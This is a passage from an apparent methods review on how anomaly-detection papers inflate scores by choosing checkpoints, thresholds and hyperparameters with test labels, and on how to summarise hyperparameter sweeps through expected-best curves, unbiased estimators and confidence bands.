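Test labels can affect a detector's reported score even if it trains only on normal data. Many detectors train this way, and their papers correctly say that training needs no labelled anomalies. But after each epoch, or every few epochs, the program may use the test labels to compute the AUROC and save the network if the AUROC is the highest so far. When training ends, it loads the saved checkpoint and reports its AUROC on the same test points. The labels never affect the weight updates, which use only normal data, but they determine which of perhaps several hundred networks the paper describes.

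Lu and Yan traced how UB-GOLD, the benchmark for detecting unusual whole graphs, came to choose checkpoints by test AUROC. On 6 May 2024, its developers set aside some normal graphs for validation, but computing an AUROC also requires anomalous graphs. Later that day they added code that keeps the checkpoint with the highest validation AUROC, and the next day they replaced the validation set with the test set, which is still labeled as validation data in the code. By the end of the month, all 12 detectors in the benchmark used this template. Eight of them also stop training after 30 evaluations without a better test AUROC.

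Outside UB-GOLD, eight of 14 code bases use test labels to select checkpoints or hyperparameters, and five do not. The remaining one prints one average for the last epoch and another for the best test epoch, and Lu and Yan couldn't tell which average its paper reports.

Readers could rarely have noticed from the papers that test labels chose the stopping point. The paper on the LGKDE detector describes early stopping on a validation set, but the released code never creates one and uses the test set instead. Several other papers give no stopping rule. CVTGAD, one of the UB-GOLD detectors, is an exception because its code instructions state that the reported results come from the best test epoch and explain why.

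The most extreme case is GLADPro on AIDS, a dataset of molecules. Its AUROC is 0.55 after the first epoch and 0.34 after the last, and almost every evaluation is worse than guessing. The released code reports the first-epoch score, which comes from a network that has hardly trained. However, the audit covers particular versions of the code and can't prove that the published numbers came from them.

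### The size of the gain

To measure the effect, Lu and Yan trained 21 detectors, the 12 from UB-GOLD and nine recent ones, on nine datasets of molecules, proteins and social networks. They continued every run to the end of its training budget and evaluated it regularly. They then compared three checkpoints from the same run, so that only the selection rule differed: the one with the best test AUROC, the final one, and the one that gave the lowest average anomaly score to normal graphs held out from training. The last two can be chosen without labelled anomalies.

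The table gives the mean gain, in points, from using test labels to choose the stopping point. One point is 0.01 of AUROC. One of the nine recent detectors has no checkpoints, which leaves eight.

| Detectors | Source of the anomalies | Gain over the final checkpoint | Gain over the choice on normal graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 from UB-GOLD | same dataset as the normal graphs | 5.12 | 4.13 |
| 8 recent | same dataset as the normal graphs | 6.69 | 7.47 |
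| 12 from UB-GOLD | another dataset | 9.84 | 8.11 |

The mean gain of 5.12 points has a 95% interval of 3.97 to 6.24, which accounts for variation across datasets but not across detectors. Lu and Yan set their criteria after a pilot with four of the 12 detectors, which could have made the result look more certain than it is. But the other eight detectors also each gained at least two points on average over both alternatives.

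Comparing against the final checkpoint could exaggerate the gain, because that checkpoint is only about 0.1 points better than one picked at random. But choosing the checkpoint on normal graphs, which did best among the label-free rules that covered all 12 detectors, still left a gap of 4.13.

Five points is a large difference on this benchmark. When checkpoints are selected using normal graphs, only 5.1 points separate the fourth-best of the 21 detectors (67.6) from the sixteenth-best, GLocalKD (62.5). GLocalKD scores 66.4 when its checkpoint is selected using test labels, which would rank it fifth against the other detectors' label-free scores.

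The stopping rule can also affect whether a neural network seems worth using. InfoGraph-IF, which learns a description of each graph and then runs isolation forest on it, scores 69.5 when test labels choose the checkpoint and 59.8 at the final checkpoint. A reference method that combines simple counts of nodes, edges, labels and small substructures falls between the two, at 62.1.

### Better checkpoints or lucky ones?

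Lu and Yan used three checks to separate real improvement from luck, all on the UB-GOLD detectors and eight of the nine datasets.

The label-permutation check measures how much choosing a checkpoint by its test AUROC raises the score when no checkpoint is really better than another. A program randomly shuffles the test labels among the graphs, which keeps the number of anomalies the same but removes any connection between labels and graphs. It then recomputes the AUROC of every checkpoint and subtracts the final checkpoint's AUROC from the highest. The difference averaged 3.80 points over 200 shuffles per run, compared with 5.32 points for the real labels. The upward bias of a maximum over noisy scores can therefore produce, by itself, a gain 71% as large as the real one.

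Luck may account for less than 71% of the real gain. The shuffled-label check searches every evaluation, whereas UB-GOLD's own rule often stops early. Shuffling also makes all the candidate checkpoints equally good, which is when luck matters most. If one checkpoint is far better than the rest under the real labels, it would be chosen regardless of luck. In the experiment with anomalies from another dataset, shuffled labels produced less than half of the real gain for eight of the 12 detectors.

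The seed-transfer check applies the best epoch from one training run to a new run with a different seed. For example, if a detector reaches its best test AUROC at epoch 40 with one seed, Lu and Yan train it with another seed and compare the new run's epoch-40 checkpoint with its final one. On average, the transferred epoch scored 2.55 points higher than the final one, about half of the 5.32 points gained by picking the best epoch within a single run.

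A gain that transfers suggests that a detector tends to perform best at a certain stage of training. For InfoGraph-IF, 7.15 of the 10.13 points transferred. SIGNET, one of the strongest detectors, scored 2.69 points lower at the transferred epoch than at the end of training. The half that doesn't transfer may include real advantages specific to one run. Some of the luck may also transfer, since the test graphs stay the same.

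The split-test-set check, mentioned briefly earlier, keeps the training run and changes the graphs. A program divides the test graphs at random into two halves with about the same share of anomalies. It chooses a checkpoint by AUROC on one half and measures it on the other. For comparison, it also chooses a checkpoint on the very half used for measuring, as UB-GOLD's loop does. These are the averages over 200 splits:

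| How the checkpoint is chosen | AUROC on the measuring half, in points |
|---|---|
| Final checkpoint | 61.64 |
| Lowest average score on held-out normal graphs | 62.64 |
| Best AUROC on the other half | 64.50 |
| Best AUROC on the measuring half itself | 68.14 |

Choosing a checkpoint with labels from the half of the test graphs not used for scoring raises the score by 2.86 points over the final checkpoint. Choosing with labels from the scored half adds another 3.64 points. Both choices use about the same number of labelled graphs, so the two checkpoints should do equally well on new graphs, on average. The extra 3.64 points, 56% of the total gain of 6.50, therefore come from scoring the checkpoint on the same graphs used to choose it.

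The share is probably somewhat lower on full test sets, because smaller sets are noisier. The total gain on full test sets was 5.48 points for the same runs. For the BZR molecules, for example, each measuring half has only 40 graphs, and just eight or nine of them are normal because UB-GOLD treats the larger class as anomalous. A random detector's AUROC on such a half has a standard deviation of about 11 points, by the formula given earlier.

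Results also varied widely around the average. With labels from the other half, InfoGraph-IF gained 8.44 points over its final checkpoint, while SIGNET lost 1.45. SIGNET's gain from test selection may therefore have been entirely luck, although the interval for its 1.45-point loss is wide (−5.94 to 3.68).

### Why reuse of public test sets is a different practice

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) and *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) might seem to make this less worrying. Lu and Yan cite both for the finding that repeated use of large public test sets caused little overfitting.

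That finding concerns test sets reused across studies, where the influence is slow and indirect because one group's published result affects what the next group tries. UB-GOLD's loop uses the test set directly, taking the maximum test score over all evaluations in each run until it stops.

An unlimited supply of test graphs would remove only the 3.64 points, and the gain from checkpoints that really are better would remain. Someone training an image classifier can usually get that gain without using the test labels, by choosing the checkpoint on their own labelled images, but a user without labelled anomalies can't.

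### Smaller effects on settings and rankings

Tuning hyperparameters by test AUROC, which UB-GOLD's paper disclosed, mattered less. Lu and Yan trained each detector with the tuned settings and again with the defaults from its code, choosing checkpoints on normal graphs both times. The tuned settings were 1.53 points better on average, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.42. Most of the improvement came from two detectors, OCGTL (8.76 points) and CVTGAD (4.53), while two others did slightly worse when tuned. When the anomalies came from another dataset, tuning brought no clear benefit, and GLocalKD was almost 11 points better with its defaults.

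The 1.53 points combine the effects of tuning and of using labels, because tuning on normal data might also have helped. The figure may also be too low if earlier researchers chose the defaults on these same datasets. Still, the search the paper disclosed seems to have affected scores less than the checkpoint rule it left out.

With tuned settings, CVTGAD and SIGNET had the two highest AUROC scores under all three checkpoint rules. CVTGAD led with selection on test labels (76.1 against 74.7) and at the final checkpoint (71.0 against 70.7), while SIGNET led with selection on normal graphs (71.6 against 71.1). But with default settings CVTGAD came fourth, and by AUPRC, OCGTL led under both label-free rules.

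Detectors lower in the ranking did change places, but test labels were not the only cause. Kendall's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For the UB-GOLD detectors, it was 0.76 between the rankings from checkpoints chosen on test labels and those chosen on normal graphs. It was 0.70 between the rankings from the two label-free rules, which use either the final checkpoint or the one chosen on normal graphs. GLADMamba ranked third under the first of these rules and twelfth under the second. With only nine datasets, no difference between two detectors was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

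If every detector in a table uses the same checkpoint rule, the scores may all be too high while their order stays roughly right. Mixing rules within a table distorts the comparison more, as in the GLocalKD example.

### A change of leader in open-set detection

Hossain and colleagues found a case where the top of the ranking changed. They studied open-set detection, where researchers have a few labelled anomalies and so can choose the epoch without using test labels. They re-ran two published detectors, DEMO and NSReg, alongside OUTPOST, which they built for the study. All three used the same splits, ten seeds and 400 epochs. Each detector trained on 50 anomalies of one kind and 5% of the normal nodes. The validation set had 30 more anomalies of that kind, and the test set also included kinds absent from the training data.

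The table shows which detector had the highest mean AUROC under each rule. The last column gives OUTPOST's bonus, which is its AUROC at the best test epoch minus its AUROC at the best validation epoch.

| Graph | Anomalies | Leader at best test epoch | Leader at best validation epoch | OUTPOST's bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | relabelled classes | DEMO | NSReg | 0.079 |
| Computers | relabelled classes | OUTPOST | NSReg | 0.080 |
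| CS | relabelled classes | OUTPOST | OUTPOST | 0.045 |
| ogbn-arxiv | relabelled classes | NSReg | NSReg | 0.017 |
| ogbn-mag | relabelled classes | (only OUTPOST could run) | (only OUTPOST could run) | 0.020 |
| T-Finance | real fraud | NSReg | NSReg | 0.014 |
| Amazon | real fraud | NSReg | NSReg | 0.011 |
| Yelp | real fraud | OUTPOST | OUTPOST | 0.002 |

Switching from the best test epoch to the best validation epoch changes the leader on two of the seven graphs where all three detectors ran. The evidence is stronger for Computers, where OUTPOST beat NSReg by 0.014 at the best test epoch, on nine of ten seeds, and lost by 0.014 at the best validation epoch, on eight of ten. Only the difference at the best test epoch is statistically significant. On Photo, DEMO fell from first to last, but its differences from OUTPOST were not significant under either rule. By AUPRC, OUTPOST led on Computers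 under both rules.

Before the relevant runs, the researchers recorded 40 predictions, each with the outcome that would refute it. Seventeen came true, twelve proved false, and the rest were mixed, inconclusive or out of date by the end. Publishing twelve failures is a good sign, but none of the predictions was about a change of leader or the size of the bonus, so registering them gives those results little protection against hindsight.

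The size of the bonus is more convincing evidence than the changes of leader. Hossain and colleagues compared OUTPOST with each rival on seven graphs, giving 14 score differences at the best test epoch. The median size of these differences was 0.014, and 13 were smaller than 0.045, the lowest bonus on the three small graphs with relabelled classes. On those graphs, changing the stopping rule usually changed a score more than changing the detector did. The mean scores of DEMO and NSReg imply similar bonuses, from 0.041 to 0.114 on the three small graphs and from 0.005 to 0.014 on the fraud graphs.

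Three fraud graphs are too few to settle why the bonus is so much smaller on real fraud. Hossain and colleagues attribute the difference to how the benchmark was made, since a relabelled class is an ordinary class of products or papers that someone has declared anomalous. But the fraud graphs also have only one kind of anomaly, so the validation anomalies resemble those in the test set. On Photo, the validation set contains one kind and the test set two, and the bonus on the unseen kind alone was 0.178. Unseen kinds can't be the full explanation either, because ogbn-arxiv and ogbn-mag also have them and show much smaller bonuses.

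Choosing the stopping point with test labels can also make a component of a detector look more useful than it is. OUTPOST uses pseudo-labelling, which treats the model's own confident predictions on unlabelled nodes as labels. On Photo, removing pseudo-labelling together with a related filter lowered AUROC by 0.038 at the best test epoch but by only 0.015 at the best validation epoch, and the smaller drop was not significant. A component that makes scores vary more between epochs tends to raise the highest score, even if it does little for the typical epoch.

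### A tie band narrower than the noise

Choosing on validation data avoids using the test labels, but validation scores are noisy too. Hossain and colleagues had this problem when they tuned hyperparameters. They averaged each configuration's validation AUROC over three seeds and kept the default in a tie, which they defined as a difference within 0.002, but that margin was smaller than the standard error.

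On Yelp, the difference between two configurations varied from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.0134. The average difference over n seeds then has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{0.0134}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which is 0.0077 for three seeds and 0.0042 for ten. Getting it down to 0.002 takes (0.0134/0.002)², or about 45 seeds. The other graphs need between 11 and 51. If the differences are roughly normal, two equally good configurations on Yelp will look more than 0.002 apart in about 80% of comparisons with three seeds. The tie band then does very little to stop a lucky configuration from replacing the default.

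Four of the chosen settings differed from the default, and Hossain and colleagues repeated three of them with ten seeds. OUTPOST's new setting for Amazon had beaten the default by 0.0057 on validation data. That lead disappeared with ten seeds, and the new setting did worse than the default on the test set for nine of them. NSReg's new setting for Photo also lost its advantage. Of the three, only NSReg's new setting for Amazon kept its advantage, with a test improvement of 0.0054.

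The failed choice for OUTPOST led by about 1.5 times the typical standard error on that graph, so a somewhat wider band would not have caught it. It was also the best of 14 configurations.

### Copied baselines that were too low and too high

Papers copy baseline scores from one another, and Hossain and colleagues could check some of these scores against their own runs. For the comparison, they took each run's result from the epoch that scored best on the test set, which is probably how the published scores were chosen too.

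| Graph | DEMO, published | DEMO, re-run | NSReg, published | NSReg, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 0.902 | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.876 |
| Computers | 0.844 | 0.778 | 0.740 | 0.837 |
| CS | 0.945 | 0.965 | 0.903 | 0.970 |

In the re-runs, NSReg scored higher than its published results on all three graphs, while DEMO scored lower on Photo and Computers and higher on CS. In the published results, DEMO is ahead of NSReg on all three graphs, by as much as 0.104 on Computers. In the re-runs, NSReg is ahead by 0.059 on Computers and 0.005 on CS.

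Longer training explains part of the change. NSReg's AUROC on Photo was 0.812 after 201 epochs, the length set in its released code, and 0.876 after 400. A longer run also gives the best-epoch rule more epochs to choose from. But on Computers, NSReg reached 0.809 with the shorter training, well above the published 0.740, so something else must also differ, such as the data splits. The re-runs are not conclusive, because they left out one computationally demanding part of DEMO, though that part made almost no difference in a test on Photo.

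Copied baseline scores can be too high or too low, so a reader can't treat them as cautious estimates. A new detector with an AUROC of 0.80 on Computers would look like a clear improvement over NSReg's published score but would be worse than the re-run.

Lu and Yan found larger errors with simpler causes. For some detectors, UB-GOLD's code collected anomaly scores in one pass over the test graphs and labels in another, shuffling the graphs each time, so the scores and labels did not match. After Lu and Yan corrected the pairing, the two InfoGraph detectors exceeded their published results on most datasets, by up to 38 points. The mismatch probably explains much of this difference. The paper on GLASS, one of the recent detectors, repeats 89 of 90 baseline values from UB-GOLD. But GLASS treats the rarer class as anomalous, while UB-GOLD treats the more common class as anomalous on five datasets,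 so the values copied for those datasets are for a different task.

### Alarm thresholds set on test labels

AUROC can be computed without a threshold, but a factory needs one to accept or reject each part. Papers that report accuracy, recall or F1 also need one, and some choose it using the test labels. *The Threshold Paradox* (Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi, 2026) studies this practice on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of 15 kinds of industrial objects and materials. One of its examples is CFlow-AD, which uses the threshold with the highest F1 on the test set.

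They compared such thresholds with thresholds set using only normal training images. To set the latter, they estimated the distribution of anomaly scores on normal images and used its 97.5th percentile as the threshold. They tested both kinds on Dinomaly, a leading detector, and on their own modified version of it.

| Detector | Threshold from | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinomaly | test labels | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
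| Dinomaly | normal training images | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Modified version | test labels | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Modified version | normal training images | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The original is slightly better than the modified version with test labels, but much worse without them. Both of Dinomaly's rows use the same trained network, so its AUROC would not reveal the problem.

Dinomaly's fall to 0.79 reflects the particular label-free threshold used, as well as how much test labels inflate a score. A recall of 1.00 means all its errors are false alarms. The rounded figures imply that about 70% of the test images show defects and that the threshold rejects roughly seven in ten of the good ones. A threshold at the 97.5th percentile should reject only about 2.5% of new normal images if their scores follow the same distribution as those used to set it. Cools and colleagues report that Dinomaly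 gives lower scores to normal training images than to normal test images, which puts the threshold too low. Another label-free threshold might therefore work much better for Dinomaly. The study covers one dataset, and the modified detector is the researchers' own.

The paper also tests thresholds set using only some of the defects. With 10% of the defective images, the threshold missed 30 of 92 defects in leather and 58 of 119 in screws. When two related kinds of surface damage on tiles were left out, it missed 28 of 30 defects. These numbers are hard to generalise because it is unclear how the thresholds were chosen. The paper says they maximise AUROC, but AUROC is the same for every threshold.

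Wrong labels cause a further problem. Cools and colleagues found images in the MVTec AD test set that show visible defects, such as a cracked hazelnut and a zipper with misaligned teeth, but are labeled "good". If such an image has a high anomaly score, raising the threshold above that score increases the measured accuracy, but a real defect with the same score then passes inspection.

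## How should the results of a full sweep be summarised?

Suppose a researcher draws five configurations of a detector at random, runs each on the same dataset, and gets AUROCs of 0.70, 0.78, 0.80, 0.84 and 0.92. A results table usually has room for one or two numbers per detector, so she has to decide what to report.

The mean AUROC, 0.808, is what a user can expect from picking one of the five configurations at random. Getting the maximum, 0.92, would require knowing which one is best. Quantiles describe the risk of a bad pick. One of the five configurations scores only 0.70. In a larger sweep, the 10th percentile is the AUROC that about nine in ten random picks would reach.

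The mean can hide the risk of picking a bad setting. A detector that scores 0.80 with every setting has the same mean as one that scores 0.95 with three quarters of its settings and 0.35 with the rest. A user without labels who picked one of the bad settings would probably never find out, so she may prefer the first detector.

The best result in a sweep can be far above the mean. Goldstein and Uchida (2016), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Multivariate Data*, ran the cluster-based detector CBLOF with between 10 and 50 clusters. On a breast-cancer dataset, its mean AUROC was 0.30, which is worse than guessing, but individual results ranged from 0.10 to 0.94, with no relation to the number of clusters. A paper that included only the best run could have reported 0.94.

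Publishing every score lets readers compute any summary they like. But ten detectors on 50 datasets produce 500 distributions, so the main text still needs a shorter summary.

### What does the ± stand for?

Many papers print a mean with a standard deviation, and readers have to work out what varied. Let Y be the score of a run with a random configuration θ and a random seed. Its variance has two parts:

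$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{Var}_\theta\big(E[Y\mid\theta]\big)+E_\theta\big(\operatorname{Var}[Y\mid\theta]\big)$$

The first term is the variance between configurations after averaging over seeds, and the second is the seed variance of a typical configuration. Rerunning one configuration with five seeds estimates only that configuration's seed variance. A sweep with one run per configuration estimates the sum of the two terms. To separate them, a researcher has to run at least some configurations more than once.

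The same table can mix spread across hyperparameter settings with spread across random runs. On satellite images, Goldstein and Uchida report 0.815 ± 0.113 for LOF and 0.832 ± 0.037 for aLOCI, a detector that involves randomness. LOF's spread covers values of k from 10 to 50, while aLOCI's covers 20 runs at the recommended settings, although the table's caption describes all the spreads as covering k. A reader could easily conclude that aLOCI is three times as stable as LOF. Goldstein and Uchida also compare different kinds of spread when they treat aLOCI's standard deviations as a sign that it is less stable than the other detectors.

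Confusing the spread over seeds with the spread over configurations matters less for users who can tune well. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compared the two in policy learning, where a program learns which actions to take. Scores varied more across configurations than across seeds in 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset, but among the best quarter of configurations the two spreads were about equal. So a ± over seeds may be a reasonable guide for someone who can find a good configuration, but it is far too small for someone who picks one at random. Writing "± over 5 seeds" or "± over 50 configurations" would prevent the confusion.

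### The best score as a function of the tuning budget

In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed that researchers report the expected best score after one trial, two trials, and so on up to the number they ran. The resulting curve starts at the mean score and ends at the maximum. The paper covers language processing, where validation labels are usually available.

The derivation assumes a random search, in which each configuration is an independent draw. Let F(v) be the probability that a random configuration scores v or less. The best of n configurations scores v or less only if all n of them do, so

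$$P\big(\max(V_1,\dots,V_n)\le v\big)=F(v)^n$$

Nobody knows F, but a researcher who has run B configurations can estimate it by the share of her scores that are at most v. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest as v₍₁₎, …, v₍B₎, and no ties, the estimated expected best of n is

$$\hat V_n=\sum_{j=1}^{B} v_{(j)}\left[\left(\frac{j}{B}\right)^n-\left(\frac{j-1}{B}\right)^n\right]$$

For n = 2, the weights on the five AUROCs are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and the formula gives 0.848. For n = 1, every weight is 1/5, so the formula gives the mean.

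In their experiments, which method did better often depended on the tuning budget. On a task that sorts film reviews into five grades, logistic regression, a simple classifier, had higher expected accuracy than a neural network for budgets of fewer than about ten trials, and the neural network did better with larger budgets. They also used the curve to estimate how much tuning had gone into a published score. For BiDAF, a question-answering network, the expected best score reached the published one after 55 trials, or about 18 days on one graphics processor. The original paper reported no tuning budget, and BiDAF's developers may have needed fewer trials if they knew from experience where to look.

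### Is an unbiased estimate better?

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average for any budget above one, unless all configurations score the same. With five scores and a budget of two, for example, the formula averages over all 25 ordered pairs, including five that repeat a configuration. Those five pairs lower the estimate because the second trial can't improve on the first, whereas a real search over continuous settings draws a new configuration every time.

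Their alternative averages the best score over all subsets of n different configurations:

$$\hat U_n=\sum_{j=1}^{B} v_{(j)}\,\frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}$$

The fraction is the share of subsets in which v₍j₎ is the highest score. Five configurations form ten pairs. The best score is 0.92 in four of them, 0.84 in three, 0.80 in two and 0.78 in one, so the estimate is the average, 0.858. The biased estimate also includes pairs in which the same configuration is drawn twice. These make up a fifth of its pairs and average 0.808, the mean score of the five configurations, so the biased estimate is 0.8 × 0.858 + 0.2 × 0.808 = 0.848.

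| Tuning budget | Biased estimate | Unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| 2 | 0.848 | 0.858 |
| 3 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| 4 | 0.881 | 0.904 |
| 5 | 0.890 | 0.920 |

The bias grows with the spread of the scores, so it hurts methods that are hard to tune. Tang and colleagues simulated hyperparameter searches based on real results from two document classifiers. With 25 trials per classifier, the biased estimates on average ranked the easily tuned classifier higher at budgets of 20 to 25, even though the other was better at those budgets.

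Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, replied that bias is only part of the error. An estimate that is right on average can still vary so much that it is usually further from the truth than a biased one. In their simulation with 30 trials per search, the unbiased estimate had the highest variance, and the original one had the lowest mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. They also tried an estimator with even more bias, which had the lowest variance and would give 0.841 for the best of two in the example.

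Dodge and colleagues then checked how often each estimator ranks the wrong model first. They ran 100 trials each of a neural network and a simpler text classifier, and the network did better at every budget. When they repeatedly drew only 15 to 30 of these trials for each model, the unbiased estimator ranked the simpler model first more often than either biased one did. They therefore recommend the original formula.

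This test puts the unbiased estimator at a disadvantage because it sets the budget n equal to the number of trials B. At n = B, the unbiased estimate is just the highest observed score, as in the last row of the table. The test also covers only one pair of models, and Tang and colleagues had found a pair for which the bias led to the wrong winner. The safest course is to run many more trials than the largest budget on the curve. With 100 trials, Dodge and colleagues found that all three estimators gave very similar curves.

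Many anomaly-detection sweeps run a complete grid instead of a random sample. The scores then cover every configuration in the grid, so there is nothing left to estimate apart from seed noise. The biased formula gives exactly the expected best score of n draws that may repeat, and the unbiased formula gives the expected best score of n different configurations. The unbiased formula is the natural choice for a grid because nobody would deliberately try the same configuration twice.

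### How many runs does a tuning curve need?

Both formulas give a single line without showing its uncertainty. Researchers usually compute an interval with the bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores many times. It works badly here because resampling can never produce a score above the observed maximum. In the simulations of Tang and colleagues, with 50 trials per search, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time once the budget reached 20.

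Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, gave the first valid confidence bands for these curves. The method uses the fact that, if scores vary continuously, the true percentile of the i-th lowest of B scores follows a known distribution, whatever the scores themselves look like:

$$F\big(v_{(i)}\big)\sim\mathrm{Beta}(i,\;B+1-i)$$

This bounds F at every observed score. Raising the bounds to the power n bounds the distribution of the best of n scores, and the medians of those bounds give the band at budget n. They prefer the median to the mean because it is easier to interpret (half of all searches do better) and because a tiny chance of an extreme score can't distort it.

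The upper end is so uncertain because many configurations may be better than the best of 20 runs. The percentile of that best run follows Beta(20, 1), whose 5% point is 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86, so there is a 5% chance that about one configuration in seven, or more, is better.

A researcher needs about 6.25 × k runs to bound the curve from above for the first k trials at 80% confidence. The 20 runs per detector in BOND would bound it for only about the first three. In a reanalysis of the document classifiers, one sample of 25 runs suggested that the harder-to-tune model eventually wins, and another suggested that it never does. The bands overlapped in both samples, so 25 runs can't settle the question. A large difference takes less data to detect. With 48 runs each, the bands for two versions of the language model DeBERTa were separate over a meaningful part of the curve, which Lourie and colleagues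 count as strong evidence that the newer version is better.

Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, got more out of the same number of runs by assuming a shape for the distribution. Near the best configuration, the expected loss is roughly a quadratic bowl. The configurations within a given distance of the lowest loss y* then fill an ellipsoid, whose volume gives

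$$P(Y\le y)\propto (y-y^*)^{\gamma/2}$$

Here γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, the number of directions in which the loss really changes. A separate term adds normally distributed seed noise. In tests on 1,024 runs in each of three tasks, the model fitted the best 34% to 57% of configurations well. With 48 runs, the older bands gave no useful upper limit beyond a budget of eight, while the new ones extended past 48.

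Of their three tasks, Lourie and colleagues scored language modelling by the loss that training reduces, and text classification and image classification by the error rate, which usually falls along with that loss. An anomaly detector trains without labels, so nothing guarantees that its AUROC has a smooth peak inside the range searched. If the best value is at the edge of the range, a bowl shape does not fit the scores.

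Too few runs can also hide a pattern altogether. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained small language models of several sizes and looked for the usual smooth relation between size and loss. With 4 configurations per size they couldn't see it. With 64 it was clear, and with 256 it was accurate. In the smallest models, 7.9% of random configurations came within a set margin of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% in models over 30 times larger. If a share p of configurations is good enough, the number of trials needed for a 95% chance of finding one is

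$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

or 37 trials for the smallest models and 10 for the larger ones. This share would be a useful summary for anomaly detectors too, for users who have labels to recognise a good configuration when they find one.

### What changes when the user has no labels

Language researchers compute the tuning curve on validation data and keep the test set for the end. Anomaly-detection benchmarks often have only test labels, and at every budget above one configuration, a curve computed on those labels relies on the user being able to tell which configuration did best. If she can't, trying more configurations doesn't help, and the relevant point is still the mean at a budget of one.

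Goldstein and Uchida reported means over k because they considered choosing "a good k" to suit the outcome to be training on the test labels. They noted that averaging over k corresponds to picking k at random, as many users do. Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2023), in *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data*, also averaged AUROC over settings when they compared 32 detectors on 52 datasets.

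Luck on the test set also inflates the curve, as it does any maximum. The confidence bands don't cover this error, because they show how the curve would vary with other configurations on the same test points.

For a user with a few labels, the researcher can draw a more honest curve by choosing on one set of labelled points and scoring on another. Suppose the five configurations have these AUROCs:

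| Small labelled set | Test set |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 |

Averaging over all subsets as before, but letting the small labelled set choose the winner of each subset, gives the right-hand column below:

| Tuning budget | Test AUROC, chosen on test labels | Test AUROC, chosen on the small set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| 2 | 0.858 | 0.826 |
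| 3 | 0.884 | 0.828 |
| 4 | 0.904 | 0.808 |
| 5 | 0.920 | 0.780 |

The curve computed on test labels can never fall, but the curve for configurations chosen on the small validation set can, because a longer search is more likely to find a configuration that scores too high on that set. The numbers in this example are invented. In the study by Soenen and colleagues, though, the one-class SVM did worse after tuning on a validation set than with its defaults, and something similar may have happened there.

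### Is it fair to average over an arbitrary grid?

The main objection to the mean is that it can depend on hyperparameter values nobody wants to use. If a detector's inventor has good reasons to recommend k = 20 but the detector fails at extreme values, a sweep that includes k = 2 and k = 500 may lower its mean without giving users any information they need. In MacrOData's comparison, DTE-NP had a significant lead with its recommended k, but not when its results were averaged over k.

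Unequal grids make the problem worse. These are some of the results from Bouman and colleagues:

| Detector | Settings averaged | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ABOD, based on angles between points | 1 | 0.747 |
| Isolation forest | 4 | 0.764 |
| Autoencoder | 9 | 0.720 |
| DeepSVDD | 9 | 0.593 |
| CBLOF without its weighting by cluster size | 117 | 0.741 |
| CBLOF | 117 | 0.519 |

ABOD's "mean" is the result for a single hand-picked value, so comparing it with an average over 117 settings isn't quite fair. But differences between grids don't explain every gap in the results. The two versions of CBLOF used the same 117 settings and differ by 0.22, which suggests that the weighting is responsible. The autoencoder and DeepSVDD also shared a grid, but it varied only the shape of the network, and the shapes tested may suit one method better than the other.

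A grid can also be too narrow to include the best settings. On a dataset of speech recordings, Goldstein and Uchida report a mean AUROC of 0.497 ± 0.010 for kNN with k from 10 to 50, which is close to chance throughout. With k between 2 and 4, almost all the neighbour-based detectors did much better, with AUROCs of up to 0.78. They had started at k = 10 because results below that fluctuated, and supported the choice with a plot of AUROCs on the breast-cancer data. Including the small values would hardly have changed the mean, which would be only 0.52 even if kNN scored 0.78 at all three of them and about 0.5 everywhere else. The maximum, however, would rise from about 0.5 to 0.78. A user who picked k at random could then expect 0.52, but a researcher would also want to know about the 0.78.

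Publishing the search space partly answers the objection, because readers can then judge whether they would have considered the same values. It works best if the researcher fixes the range before seeing any results. Otherwise she can raise the mean by trimming the grid or the maximum by extending it.

It also helps to report the default configuration's score separately. If it is well above the mean, the method's inventor can show that the recommended default is worth using. *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (2026) reports each method's default next to its best single configuration and its best configuration per dataset, and lists how many configurations it tried. It omits the mean, so readers can't tell how well a randomly chosen configuration would do on average.

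Default settings are not always a good choice. In *UniOD*, kNN, the one-class SVM and DeepSVDD were among the detectors that did better with settings tuned on other datasets than with their defaults. However, Lourie and colleagues found weak evidence that, for the same amount of computation, leaving the newer version of DeBERTa at its default of three epochs was better than tuning the number of epochs. Good results with a default are also less convincing on the benchmark used to choose it than on new data.

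The most complete way to report a sweep is to release the score of every configuration. A reader who thinks the setting that scored 0.70 is unreasonable can then drop it and average the remaining four AUROCs, which gives 0.835. Researchers can also reanalyse released scores with newer methods. The confidence bands for the two document classifiers come from 145 and 152 runs that Tang and colleagues had published three years earlier, so nobody had to train the models again.

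The objection is much weaker when readers have the search space, the default and the individual scores. It is still a good reason not to publish a mean on its own, and not to rank detectors by small differences between means from different grids.

### Comparing two detectors across datasets
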